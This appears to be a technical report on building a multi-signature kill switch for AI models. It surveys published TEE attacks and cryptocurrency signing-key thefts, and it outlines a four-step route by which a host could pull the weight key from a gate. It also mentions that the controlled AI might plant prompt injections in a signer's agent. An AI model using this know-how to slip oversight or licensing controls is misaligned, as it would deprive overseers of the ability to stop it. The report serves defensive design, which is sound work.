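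Attackers who control the hypervisor have already used repeating ciphertext to infer secrets. Ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext, but an attacker with the right equipment can still read it as it crosses the memory bus.

The processor also doesn't check that the memory has returned the latest version of the data. Suppose a gate marks its licence "valid" and later changes it to "expired". An attacker on the memory bus can record the first ciphertext and return it when the processor next reads that address. The processor decrypts it normally, and the gate reads "valid". The Reverse Map Table blocks forbidden writes by the host's software, but it can't detect that the memory has returned an old value.

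Memory encryption can instead vary with every write. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's SGX for consumer PCs worked this way, but that Intel has discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel gave up this protection on its server processors to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The smaller amount would be enough for a gate that handled only keys, but not for a large model's weights. Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the encryption on existing processors.

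### Four attacks

#### Voltage glitching

Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, attacked the AMD Secure Processor instead of the memory. By disturbing the chip's power supply during start-up, they made the Secure Processor run firmware of their choice. They extracted the secret behind a Milan processor's attestation key and computed valid signing keys for every firmware version. Preparing the Milan server took less than four hours, and the attack succeeded after about 46 minutes on average. Shen and Qin have since extracted the same kind of secret without opening the server.

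A host could also use modified firmware to decrypt a gate's memory. The launch measurement doesn't cover the Secure Processor's firmware, so the attestation report would still look correct. Buhren and Krachenfels demonstrated the decryption on an older Zen 2 processor, which doesn't support SEV-SNP.

#### BadRAM

BadRAM makes a memory module report a false size. The processor then uses addresses with no memory of their own, which lead to memory that already has another address. An attacker can use these duplicate addresses, called aliases, to reach a protected virtual machine's memory indirectly. *Rogue Memory*, the researchers' account of the attack, describes using it to fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into protected virtual machines.

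#### Battering RAM

Battering RAM creates aliases while the machine is running. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The researchers built theirs for $50, according to SecurityWeek. The interposer behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses, letting the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. The attack affects all systems with DDR4 memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMD's Genoa and Turin processors use the newer DDR5, so signers who refuse Milan also exclude the published form of this attack.

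#### TEE.fail

TEE.fail observes the memory bus instead of redirecting addresses, and it works on DDR5. Its results differ considerably between manufacturers.

Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false reports for SGX and for TDX, Intel's counterpart to SEV-SNP, without running any protected program.

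The researchers used their false Intel reports to present another computer's genuine Nvidia attestation as their own, and then ran AI workloads with no protection. They did this without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip.

Researchers extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor, although the processor supports ciphertext hiding. The program used constant-time code from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. AMD usually recommends constant-time code against side channels, but it didn't protect the key from someone observing the memory bus.

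Chuang and colleagues do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key, probably because the AMD Secure Processor has internal memory, whereas Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe them.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Hardware | Did attestation still look valid? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitching | About $42 | AMD EPYC, Zen 1 to Zen 3; doesn't depend on the memory type | Yes; the extracted secret yields valid signatures for any firmware version | Buhren and Krachenfels |
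| BadRAM | Under $10 | AMD processors with SEV-SNP; modules whose size data the attacker can change | Yes, until AMD changed its firmware | *Rogue Memory* |
| Battering RAM | $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Probably; the redirection can begin after start-up checks have passed | SecurityWeek; The Hacker News |
| TEE.fail on AMD | Under $1,000 | Zen 5 EPYC with DDR5 | The attack took a program's key and left AMD's attestation key alone, so a report would still be genuine | Chuang and colleagues |
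| TEE.fail on Intel | Under $1,000 | Fifth-generation Xeon with DDR5 | Yes; the researchers could sign any report | Chuang and colleagues |
| TEE.fail against Nvidia's attestation | No extra equipment reported | Nvidia attestation borrowed from another computer | Yes, for an unprotected workload | Chuang and colleagues |

### The vendors' replies and AMD's alias check

In response to BadRAM, AMD updated its firmware to look for aliases when the server starts, and a flag in the attestation report shows whether the check finished. Signers should require that flag to be set, because otherwise a host could defeat the gate with $10 of equipment.

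The check doesn't catch aliases created after it runs. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on BadRAM and Battering RAM, confirms that creating aliases at runtime defeats the firmware defences added after BadRAM. The check also doesn't stop TEE.fail, which doesn't need an alias. A completed check therefore rules out one cheap attack but not all tampering with the memory bus.

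AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel (2025) takes the same position but recommends an optional integrity mode on some recent Xeon processors as additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM.

In 2021, AMD acknowledged the voltage-glitching findings but declined to make an official statement. Asad and colleagues argue that the newer attacks confirm AMD was right to exclude physical access from the threat model. That is a fair defence of AMD's claims, since the company never promised to stop these attacks. But the exclusion also means designers can't cite SEV-SNP as protection against a host willing to open the server.

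Estimates of how long the host would need to carry out TEE.fail vary. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives 15 minutes. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system's kernel. That requirement would stop many thieves but not a hostile host, which already controls the server's software.

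### What one broken machine gives the host

An attacker with enough time and money can probably break any chip. For a kill switch, the important questions are how much each break costs and whether breaking one chip helps the attacker break others.

An attestation secret extracted from a processor lets any computer pose as that one processor, even after the owner has thrown the real one away. A list of approved chips limits the damage, unless the host owns the listed chips.

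Repeating the attack isn't expensive either. Based on Buhren and Krachenfels' timings, it takes about five hours per processor, so 25 technicians each working 2,000 hours a year could extract the secrets of 10,000 Milan processors annually. Petrie's target for protecting that many chips assumed an attacker could spend up to $100,000 on each one. The equipment for the attacks above costs at most $1,000, and an attacker can reuse it.

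The weight key is a bigger problem because, once extracted from one machine, it remains fully usable elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated something similar on Secret Network, a blockchain system whose machines all share one master key inside Intel's SGX. They extracted a private key from a single machine and used it to obtain the master key, without needing to forge an attestation report. The master key exposed the confidential data of the whole network.

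A host could try the same approach on a gate:

1. It starts the genuine gate on a listed Turin processor with an interposer attached.
2. The signers receive a true report with the right measurement, current firmware and a finished alias check, so they send their key shares.
3. The host recovers the gate's private key from the memory traffic, decrypts the shares and combines them into the weight key.
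4. It decrypts its copy of the weights and runs the model on machines that have no gate.

Nobody has published such an attack on a gate, and its success would depend on the gate's software. But Chuang and colleagues took a private key from Secret Network that served a similar purpose to the gate's, and they extracted Intel's attestation key by observing a single signing operation. Erasing the gate's key immediately after use would therefore offer little protection against a similar attack.

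The signers could divide the model among ten servers and give each part its own key. The host would then have to break into all ten, but it could use the same equipment each time. For a gate, the cost of one successful theft therefore matters more than the cost per chip, and $1,000 is very small compared with the value of an advanced model.

### Are TEEs good enough for AI governance?

Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that SEV couldn't protect confidential data from a rogue administrator on any AMD processor then available. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future. According to the forum post, however, it is reasonable to rely on physical security for most purposes when TEEs are in a well-guarded data centre. These views are compatible because the risk depends on who can reach the server.

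*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers the harder case of a treaty between rival states. It accepts that today's TEEs are unacceptably vulnerable in this setting, because the inspected party has the machines and may have influence over the chip's manufacturer. According to the paper, such an adversary could extract keys from the memory bus fairly easily. Gloria Z wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, but it doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views.

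Gloria Z nevertheless regards the security problems as "numerous and fixable". Companies already sell private AI services that run in TEEs, so they have a commercial reason to improve the technology. Years of testing, more open chip designs and a willingness to give up some performance could remove many of the weaknesses. This is plausible for bugs, but the report also concedes that companies gain little from defending against extreme adversaries. Processors with repeating memory encryption will also remain in use for years, even if newer ones fix this.

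The report considers trust in the manufacturer a more fundamental problem than physical attacks. Anyone who can certify a false attestation key can produce valid attestation reports without a chip. Gloria Z therefore wants hardware designs that rival parties can inspect. One critic replied that a law could require manufacturers to show their designs to outside experts in confidence, and that the Linux kernel would be harder to audit than the hardware.

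Another of the report's objections is that a data centre could run approved software in one virtual machine and forbidden software in another, and the first machine's attestation wouldn't reveal this. Gloria Z estimates that a site with 10,000 AI chips could use a hidden 1% of its computing power to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That matters for a treaty that limits all training, but it is less serious for a gate, which only has to control one encrypted model. A second virtual machine can't run that model without the key.

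SEV-SNP is a reasonable choice for a kill switch when someone independent of the AI's operator controls the building. If the host is the adversary, SEV-SNP also needs physical safeguards that the host can't remove.

### Guarding the machine

#### Trusted hosting

The most practical remedy is to keep the server away from the party the signers want to restrain. Ordinary attestation reports don't show where a machine is, so the signers need other evidence of its location.

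Sakurai, who works for a confidential-computing company, proposes that a trusted organisation sign a certificate for each processor, using the chip's identity from a verified attestation report. Signers check the attestation as usual and confirm that the report and the certificate name the same chip. A host can't use a data centre's certificate with a report from its own machine, because the identities won't match. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for AMD. In tests with AMD attestation data, checking took less than ten milliseconds.

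The certificate is only as reliable as the organisation behind it. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's machines and leaves bad management and supply-chain tampering out of scope. KU Leuven (2025), one of the universities behind Battering RAM, warns that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could provide the necessary access. If a host issued its own certificates, they would provide no independent assurance.

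If someone extracted a Milan processor's secret before the trusted organisation bought the chip, the chip would get a valid certificate and the thief could still forge its reports. Sakurai suggests resetting Intel machines when they arrive, but a reset would not replace the secret that AMD fuses into its chips during manufacture. The organisation would therefore have to buy new processors directly and guard them from delivery onwards.

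Other schemes offer similar evidence:

- **AMD's VLEK** ties a report to one cloud provider, which Sakurai counts as useful evidence of physical protection, but signers who keep a list of chips can't rely on it.
- **Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements** let an owner certify its machines, but they support only Intel's technologies.
- **The Proof of Cloud Alliance** keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations. Members visit machines and may attach tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each addition.

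Sakurai criticises the Alliance's procedure as costly compared with a certificate from one organisation. The procedure still seems worthwhile for a kill switch, because signers who distrust each other would have little reason to trust a single organisation's certificate, and they would need to register each server only once.

#### Enclosures, cameras and inspections

If the server has to stay with the host, the signers can try to detect or prevent tampering. Gloria Z notes that cameras and locked cages deter a rogue employee in an ordinary data centre. These measures are much weaker when the host's management orders the attack, so the signers would have to control the cameras and locks themselves. They could refuse the next licence if a camera went dead, but a host that needs only 15 minutes to get the weight key would have it long before a one-day licence expired.

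Inspections face the same difficulty. An inspector may find an interposer that is still attached, but KU Leuven says an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, so a clean inspection doesn't show that nobody tampered with the machine earlier. A tamper-evident seal would help because it could show that someone had opened the server between visits. That would make it possible to meet Ansari's standard for a treaty, that cheating should leave evidence, but inspectors would find the evidence only after the weights had been stolen.

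An enclosure that cuts the power as soon as someone opens it could act in time. The gate's memory would lose its contents, and encryption would protect whatever remained. But the host could switch the server off first, then open it and fit an interposer before the next start. The enclosure would therefore need its own battery to record any opening while the server is off, and the signers would have to check that record before sending key shares to a restarted gate.

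Such an enclosure would also have to protect its own sensors and the key it uses to sign its record. It would delay repairs too, because replacing a failed memory module would require the signers' permission and probably an inspector's visit. These burdens seem acceptable for a few servers running a particularly dangerous model, but a trusted host would be far easier to manage across thousands of ordinary servers.

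## How signing keys are stolen, misused or lost

A host that can't break into the gate may find it easier to attack the signers. Nobody has operated a multi-signature kill switch, so the best evidence about how one might fail comes from cryptocurrency companies, which use m-of-n signing to protect money. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports figures for 212 incidents from Blockaid, a security company. Nearly four in five incidents exploited faulty code, but the misuse of powerful keys caused almost three quarters of the losses.

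### Stealing enough keys

In June 2022, thieves took $100 million from Harmony's Horizon bridge, a service that moved assets between blockchains (public records of transactions kept on many computers). Five computers, called validators, each had a key, and any two could approve a transfer. The thieves stole two keys, according to the security firm Halborn. Harmony had encrypted the keys, but SecurityWeek (2023) reports that the thieves decrypted them. With the 5% annual risk per key used earlier as an illustration, a 2-of-5 rule has a 2.3% annual chance of a forged approval, about half the risk of a single key and almost 20 times the risk of a 3-of-5 rule.

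In March 2022, attackers robbed Ronin, a bridge for the online game Axie Infinity, even though it required five of nine signatures. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, held four of the keys, and the attackers reached all four through the company's network after deceiving one employee. They got the fifth signature from the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains that the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf in November 2021, when the Ronin network was overloaded. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. The thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-backed tokens, together worth roughly $600 million at the time.

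Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight of nine, according to Fortune (2022), and by adding validators. In a kill switch, an 8-of-9 rule would let two refusals block a decision, so a company with four keys could stop a lawful AI whenever it liked. Spreading the keys among more institutions avoids this. Signers should also give temporary permissions an expiry date, because people forget to withdraw them.

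In the gate design, stolen key shares do more damage than stolen signing keys. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a thief with three signing keys can only keep a running gate licensed. But the host already has the encrypted weights, so if it steals three shares, it can decrypt them on any computer without a gate.

For locks built into chips, Petrie suggests using different signing keys for different batches. If a million chips were divided equally among ten keys, the theft of one key would expose 100,000 chips. But the signers would have ten keys to guard instead of one.

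### Deceiving honest signers

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without stealing any of its signing keys. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor. Bybit required at least three signatures, which it collected through a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the attack:

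1. The attackers compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and used it to alter the web page's code. The page continued to work normally for everyone except Bybit.
2. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the altered code sent a different transaction to the signer's device.
3. After the signer approved it, the code put the original details back, so the next signer probably saw a routine transfer as well.
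4. Once they had enough signatures, the attackers submitted the hidden transaction themselves. It replaced the program that controlled Bybit's wallet with one of theirs, which let them empty the wallet.

Bybit's signers approved the transaction without checking all the details on their signing devices, a practice called blind signing, according to Communications of the ACM. Carelessness only partly explains this, because the devices would have shown the important details as strings of code, and Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type a few weeks earlier. Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler wallet program with readable messages, and a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed rules.

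A licence for a gate could be just as hard to read. The launch measurement is 96 characters long in hexadecimal, and few people would compare it carefully every day. Each signer should store the approved measurements, chips and weight files on their own signing device. The device could display something like "gate version 4, chip 7 of 16, expires in 24 hours" and refuse to sign if any value is not on its lists. It must generate this text from the data it signs. If the host or a shared web page supplies the text, an attacker can show signers one licence while they sign another, as in the Bybit theft.

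The Bybit signers thought they were moving money, but they were giving up control of the wallet. A kill switch should therefore use a separate key for changes to the signer list or the threshold, so that nobody can disguise such a change as a daily renewal.

#### Misusing a signing service

Thieves can also misuse a key without copying it or deceiving its owner. On October 29, 2026, about $6.34 billion left Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that Binance found no evidence of leaked private keys. The attackers appear to have gained access to its internal signing service and used it.

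The attackers behind the Binance theft prepared for months, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). In June, they infected an engineer's computer. Binance noticed and replaced it, but the attackers had already learned his colleagues' names. In September, they offered another engineer a fake job and had him download a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software missed. In October, they used that computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines. One held a credential for running new software on Binance's servers, which the attackers used to launch the theft. These findings come from Binance's initial report, and its investigation continues.

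Storing a key in an HSM wouldn't prevent this kind of attack, because an HSM stops people from copying the key but will sign whatever an authorised user sends it. A signer's HSM should therefore require someone to press a physical button for each licence. Signers should also expect attackers to study their staff. Binance says it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026).

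A signing key can also be misused if its holder lets an AI agent approve licences. In May 2026, attackers used prompt injection to make an agent belonging to a company called Bankr approve a payment of about $216,000, CryptoPotato reports. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that the agent reads. A signer's agent could be tricked in the same way, and the AI that the licences control might write the hidden instructions itself.

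Sometimes the keys and the signers are sound but the rule they apply is faulty. Liquid Network, a Bitcoin-linked blockchain that more than 80 companies manage jointly, lost about $320 million in 2026. Liquid said nobody had compromised its key. *Bitcoin network says $405 million stolen in latest crypto hack* (The Straits Times, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars) quotes an outside expert who saw early signs of a bug that let the thieves create Liquid's own tokens. For a kill switch, the equivalent would be a gate with a programming mistake that every signer had approved.

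### Coercion and collusion

None of these thefts is known to have involved threats against signers or collusion among them, so they are poor evidence about either risk. A kill switch might be more exposed than a cryptocurrency wallet, because a government that wants to run or stop an AI can use courts and police as well as thieves.

Expiring licences provide some protection against coercion. A kidnapper can take everything with one forced cryptocurrency transfer, but would have to force three signers to renew a one-day licence every day for as long as the model is to run. Key shares lack this protection, since three coerced signers could hand over the model permanently in an afternoon.

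Some alarm systems accept a duress code, which appears to work but secretly calls for help. A gate couldn't easily do this, because the host has a copy of the gate's program and could see which keys signal duress. A better defence would be to prevent signers from releasing their shares quickly. If the shares are in bank vaults that open only after a two-day delay, the colleagues of a coerced signer have time to notice that something is wrong.

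Signers in different countries are harder for one government to compel. No country should have enough signers either to approve a decision or to block one. Under a 3-of-5 rule, approving and blocking each take three signers, so each country can have at most two, and the group needs at least three countries. A 7-of-9 rule needs at least five countries, because three refusals block a licence and each country can again have at most two signers.

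Collusion is harder to prevent because the conspirators' signatures are valid. The other signers can only make collusion easier to discover, for example by using separate signatures, which show who approved each licence.

### Flaws shared by every signing device

In 2026, thieves stole an estimated $86 million to $93 million from owners of more than 300 hardware wallets, small devices that store cryptocurrency keys offline. According to White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*, the manufacturer, Ledger, traced the affected devices to one reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an extra chip and an antenna, which captured the phrase used to restore the owner's keys and sent it to the thieves over the mobile network.

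Signers who buy devices from several makers are still vulnerable to this attack if they order them all from the same shop. They should also use different shops, and have someone open and examine a spare device from each order.

A very large quorum doesn't remove the risk of a shared flaw. Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, divided its signing key among 150 validators, needed 100 of them to sign and changed the key every three days. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that a thief nevertheless used a transaction signed with that key. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed but did not publish the explanation. A fault in the software that all the validators used seems more likely than break-ins to 100 well-separated computers within three days. Alternatively, a few operators may have controlled many of the validators.

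### When nobody can sign

A group can also lose control while every member still has a working key. In 2017, hundreds of multi-signature wallets relied on a single shared program written by Parity Technologies. Parity had installed the program without claiming ownership of it. According to the law firm Proskauer, a user called devops199 claimed ownership and then deleted the program. After that, the owners' signatures had no effect, because the program that acted on them was gone.

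The deletion froze 513,774 ether in 587 wallets, according to Parity's account, which Sophos quotes. CoinDesk's *Parity Team Publishes Postmortem on $160 Million Ether Freeze* put the value at $160 million, and the rising price had increased it to about $242 million by mid-December. Experts had audited the original wallet code, but Parity later split it into two parts, one of which became the shared program. Signers should therefore review a gate again after any reorganisation of its code, even if its functions haven't changed.

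Parity proposed ways to restore the deleted program. Hacking Distributed (2017), a security blog, urged caution because of the security risks. Any emergency procedure for a kill switch carries a similar risk, because a thief could also use whatever restores control without the signers' keys.

Losing the keys themselves is a simpler problem, and backups can solve it. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several distant places, with HSMs and strict control over who can enter the buildings. However, careless backups can reduce the number of people needed to approve a licence. If signer 1 in a 3-of-5 group keeps a copy of signer 2's key as a favour, signers 1 and 3 can approve a licence by themselves. If all five signers use the same storage company and it can read the backups, that company can approve licences alone.

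Each signer should therefore keep backups within their own institution, or divide them among people who hold nothing for another signer. For example, a signer could split a backup among three colleagues, any two of whom could restore it. The institution would still count as one of the five.

The table compares the main cases. In at least four of the six, a single weak point was enough to defeat the whole arrangement.

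| Case | Signatures required | What failed | Loss | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 2017 | Set by each wallet's owners | One program shared by 587 wallets | About $160 million, frozen | Nobody could authorise anything |
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | One company with four keys and access to a fifth signature | Roughly $600 million | Theft of m keys |
| Harmony Horizon, 2022 | 2 of 5 | Two encrypted keys | $100 million | Theft of m keys |
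| Bybit, 2025 | At least 3 | One web page used by all the signers | About $1.5 billion | Deceived signers |
| Chainflip, 2026 | 100 of 150 | Unpublished | $12 million | Probably a shared flaw |
| Binance, 2026 | No quorum reported | One internal signing service | About $6.34 billion | Misuse of a key without copying it |

### Key ceremonies

Cryptocurrency companies sign transactions all the time, often automatically. By contrast, ICANN, the organisation that looks after the internet's address system, normally uses its most important key only four times a year, in a formal ceremony at one of two guarded sites in the United States. This is the root key of the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. The key lets computers check that DNS answers are genuine.

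The key stays inside HSMs with no network connection. Seven officers from outside ICANN are assigned to each site, and at least three must be present to activate an HSM. The smartcards that activate it are kept in safe-deposit boxes at the site, and the officers keep the metal keys to those boxes. Someone who robs an officer at home therefore gets only a metal key. Seven other people hold the cards for restoring the backup, and five of them must take part.

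At ICANN's signing ceremony, an administrator follows a published script while a witness records the time of each step and any departures. Before the HSM signs anything, a representative of the company that prepared the request reads the request's hash aloud as a series of words, and everyone compares these with the words on the screen. An attacker would have to alter both the request and the representative's separate copy of the hash to deceive the participants the way the Bybit thieves deceived the signers there. ICANN streams the ceremony online and publishes the recordings and logs.

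A kill switch could use ceremonies like this to create key shares, approve a new gate or replace a signer. Ceremonies would be impractical for daily renewals, so renewal keys should be able to do as little as possible. A gate could accept them only to extend the licence of the same program, chip and weight file, which would limit what a thief could do with them.

ICANN's ceremonies normally produce signatures for the next three months. During the pandemic in April 2020, officers sent their metal keys to the site for ICANN staff to use, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures. This was a sensible way to keep the internet working, but similar measures would weaken a kill switch. Signing months of licences in advance would take away the signers' power to refuse, and sending the keys to one organisation would temporarily give it control of the quorum. Signers need an emergency plan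 that avoids both, such as trained deputies in each institution with their own access to its HSM.

ICANN had to postpone a ceremony in February 2020 because the lock on a safe had failed. Rehearsals can reveal such ordinary problems early. Every few months, organisers could ask a randomly chosen group of signers, without warning, to stop a test gate that is running a worthless model, and measure how long it takes. Signers should also occasionally restore a key from its backup. Some rehearsals should include a false licence that names an unlisted chip, to check whether three of five signers would approve it, which would be a dangerous weakness.

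### Logging every licence

Cryptocurrency theft leaves a public record because every transfer appears on a blockchain, but the victim may not notice it right away. Ronin's operators had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, after a user couldn't withdraw money. Binance's partners helped freeze nearly $3 billion of the stolen assets within a day, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Both companies promised to repay their users.

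If the host stole three signing keys, it could secretly sign an unlawful licence and give it to the gate, which might leave no trace. Nobody can freeze a model after someone has copied it, and no payment can undo the copying. Signers would therefore benefit from a public log of every licence.

Web browsers already use something similar. Some refuse to trust a website's certificate unless it comes with evidence that the issuer submitted it to public logs, a system called Certificate Transparency. A gate could likewise reject any licence without proof that it was in a log:

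1. The signers send the signed licence to the log.
2. The log adds it to a hash tree, a structure that combines the hashes of all the entries into a single value, and signs that value.
3. The log returns the signed value and the few hashes needed to connect the licence to it. For a million licences, that takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.
4. The gate checks the proof as well as the signers' signatures before it extends the deadline.

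This check must be part of the gate's measured program, or the host could remove it without the signers noticing. With separate signatures, each signer can then search the log for licences that carry their signature but that they never approved.

A dishonest log operator could show the gate one version of the records and the public another, so the gate should require proofs from several logs with different operators. If it required proofs from every log, one broken log could shut down a lawful service, so two out of three seems a reasonable rule. A fully public log would also reveal how many machines a developer uses and when. The logs could publish only a hash of each licence and show the details to the signers and approved auditors, but then fewer people could look for abuse.

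The log also does not show when thieves have decrypted the weights with stolen key shares, because anyone with enough shares can do so without a gate or a licence. The signers might not learn of the theft until someone finds the model running elsewhere.

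## Extending control to the AI chip itself

After the gate decrypts the weights, it has to copy them to AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which SEV-SNP doesn't cover. Nvidia offers a matching protection for its GPUs, which closes this gap for an encrypted model. But a host that already has a readable copy of the weights can leave that protection off. To stop such a host, the chip must be unable to work without a licence, and three published designs are intended to ensure this.

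### How a GPU joins a protected virtual machine

A virtual machine under SEV-SNP normally keeps every device out of its private memory, including the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain how the two can still exchange data:

1. Nvidia's driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key, using a method that hides the key from a host that records their messages.
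2. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report.
3. The driver encrypts the weights and puts the ciphertext in an area of shared memory called a bounce buffer.
4. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its own memory.

The model's answers return the same way. Both sides count the messages, and the count affects the encryption, so identical data produces different ciphertext each time and the receiver rejects replayed messages. AMD's encryption of ordinary memory provides neither protection. In protected mode, the GPU also disables its debugging port and performance counters, and gives the server's remote-management processor only basic health information.

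AMD's Trusted I/O would be faster because it gives the GPU direct access to memory, without a bounce buffer. Both the processor and the GPU must support such access, which Nertney and Mandakolathur described as a future option for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

When a licence expires, the gate has to clear the GPU as well as its own memory. The GPU's encryption keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, so the gate could do this by shutting down its whole virtual machine.

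Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Nvidia does aim to stop interposers on the memory bus from leaking data, but it relies on the processor's encryption to protect the server's main memory, and TEE.fail defeated that encryption. A host that steals the weight key from the gate's memory doesn't need to attack the GPU.

### Attesting the processor and the GPU together

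NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a service that checks the GPU's signed report together with the processor's SEV-SNP report. The virtual machine receives secrets, such as a model's decryption key, only after both reports pass.

A genuine SEV-SNP report and a genuine GPU report aren't enough if they come from different machines. TEE.fail demonstrates this with an attack that presents another computer's Nvidia attestation as the attacker's own. In a kill switch, the gate should therefore check the GPU directly, using a fresh nonce and the encrypted connection between them. The launch measurement covers the code that makes this check, so signers who verify the gate's SEV-SNP report also know that the gate will reject an unprotected GPU. This assurance fails if the host can forge SEV-SNP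 reports, as it can with the seed from a Milan processor.

Nvidia supplies a verifier that runs locally, which the gate could include in its measured code, so the signers don't have to rely on Nvidia's online service. They would still depend on Nvidia for the GPU's certificates and the expected firmware values, so they would have to trust Nvidia as well as AMD.

NVIDIA (2025) explains in the release notes for its August 2025 software that the GPU's driver accepts no work until a "ready" flag is set. The attestation software can set the flag, but so can the user. The gate should therefore control the flag and set it only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. With a one-day licence, the gate could easily repeat it at each renewal.

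### From one GPU to a whole rack

Papers on AI governance often describe limits that Nvidia has since removed. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (April 2025) that protected mode did not yet support work spread over several GPUs. Nvidia now supports this on its Blackwell servers and has announced it for a whole rack.

| Nvidia generation | GPUs in one protected system | Encryption between GPUs |
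|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One, or eight in a special mode | None in the eight-GPU mode |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to eight | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Yes, according to VentureBeat |

Nvidia can describe hardware features before its software supports them. The August 2025 white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes protected Blackwell systems with eight GPUs, but Nvidia's release notes from the same month allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. A user later confirmed in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s worked together with a newer driver. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for a later product add the B300. Signers should therefore base their approval on the release notes for the exact software the host will run.

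The eight-GPU Hopper mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. That may be acceptable with a trusted cloud provider, but a hostile host could try to record the traffic. Signers who distrust the host should require Blackwell or newer GPUs.

Protection reduces speed only modestly. In NVIDIA's own tests, a B300 server running a model with 397 billion parameters lost between 1% and 7.5% of its throughput. The server used Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP, so the figures could differ on AMD processors.

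The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. Nvidia says the rack is in full production. Attesting so many parts is harder than attesting one server. The abstract of an Nvidia talk at CC Summit (2026) lists attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system as a challenge. Signers would have to decide, for example, whether one switch with outdated firmware should stop the whole rack.

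The rack's processors are also Nvidia's, so SEV-SNP can't protect a gate that runs on them. A gate on a separate AMD server could check the rack and send it the weight key, but the program that later erases the key would have to run on the rack. The quorum's rules could stay the same, but the signers would need a new way to verify that program.

### Offline licensing in firmware

The quickest way to add a lock to existing AI chips is to change their firmware. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip checks for a signed licence whenever it starts or uses up its allowance, and accepts only a licence with a higher serial number than any it has used before. The firmware contains the regulator's public key.

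The design needs three security features that many chips already have. The chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, block downgrades to older firmware, and record used licences in memory that the chip's owner can't rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, but Petrie couldn't tell how much of the protected memory was free.

A chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused permanent bits. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could accept one-day licences for little more than three months. With licences of eleven and a half days, as in Petrie's example, the bits would last just over three years. Each restart would also use up a licence, so the bits could run out sooner. Petrie's alternative is nonces, which need no permanent record.

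The manufacturer has to write and sign the new firmware, so a dishonest employee with access to its signing key could remove the lock from every chip of that type. The manufacturer could also release a faulty version by mistake, and any owner who doesn't install the fix can keep running that version and exploit the flaw indefinitely.

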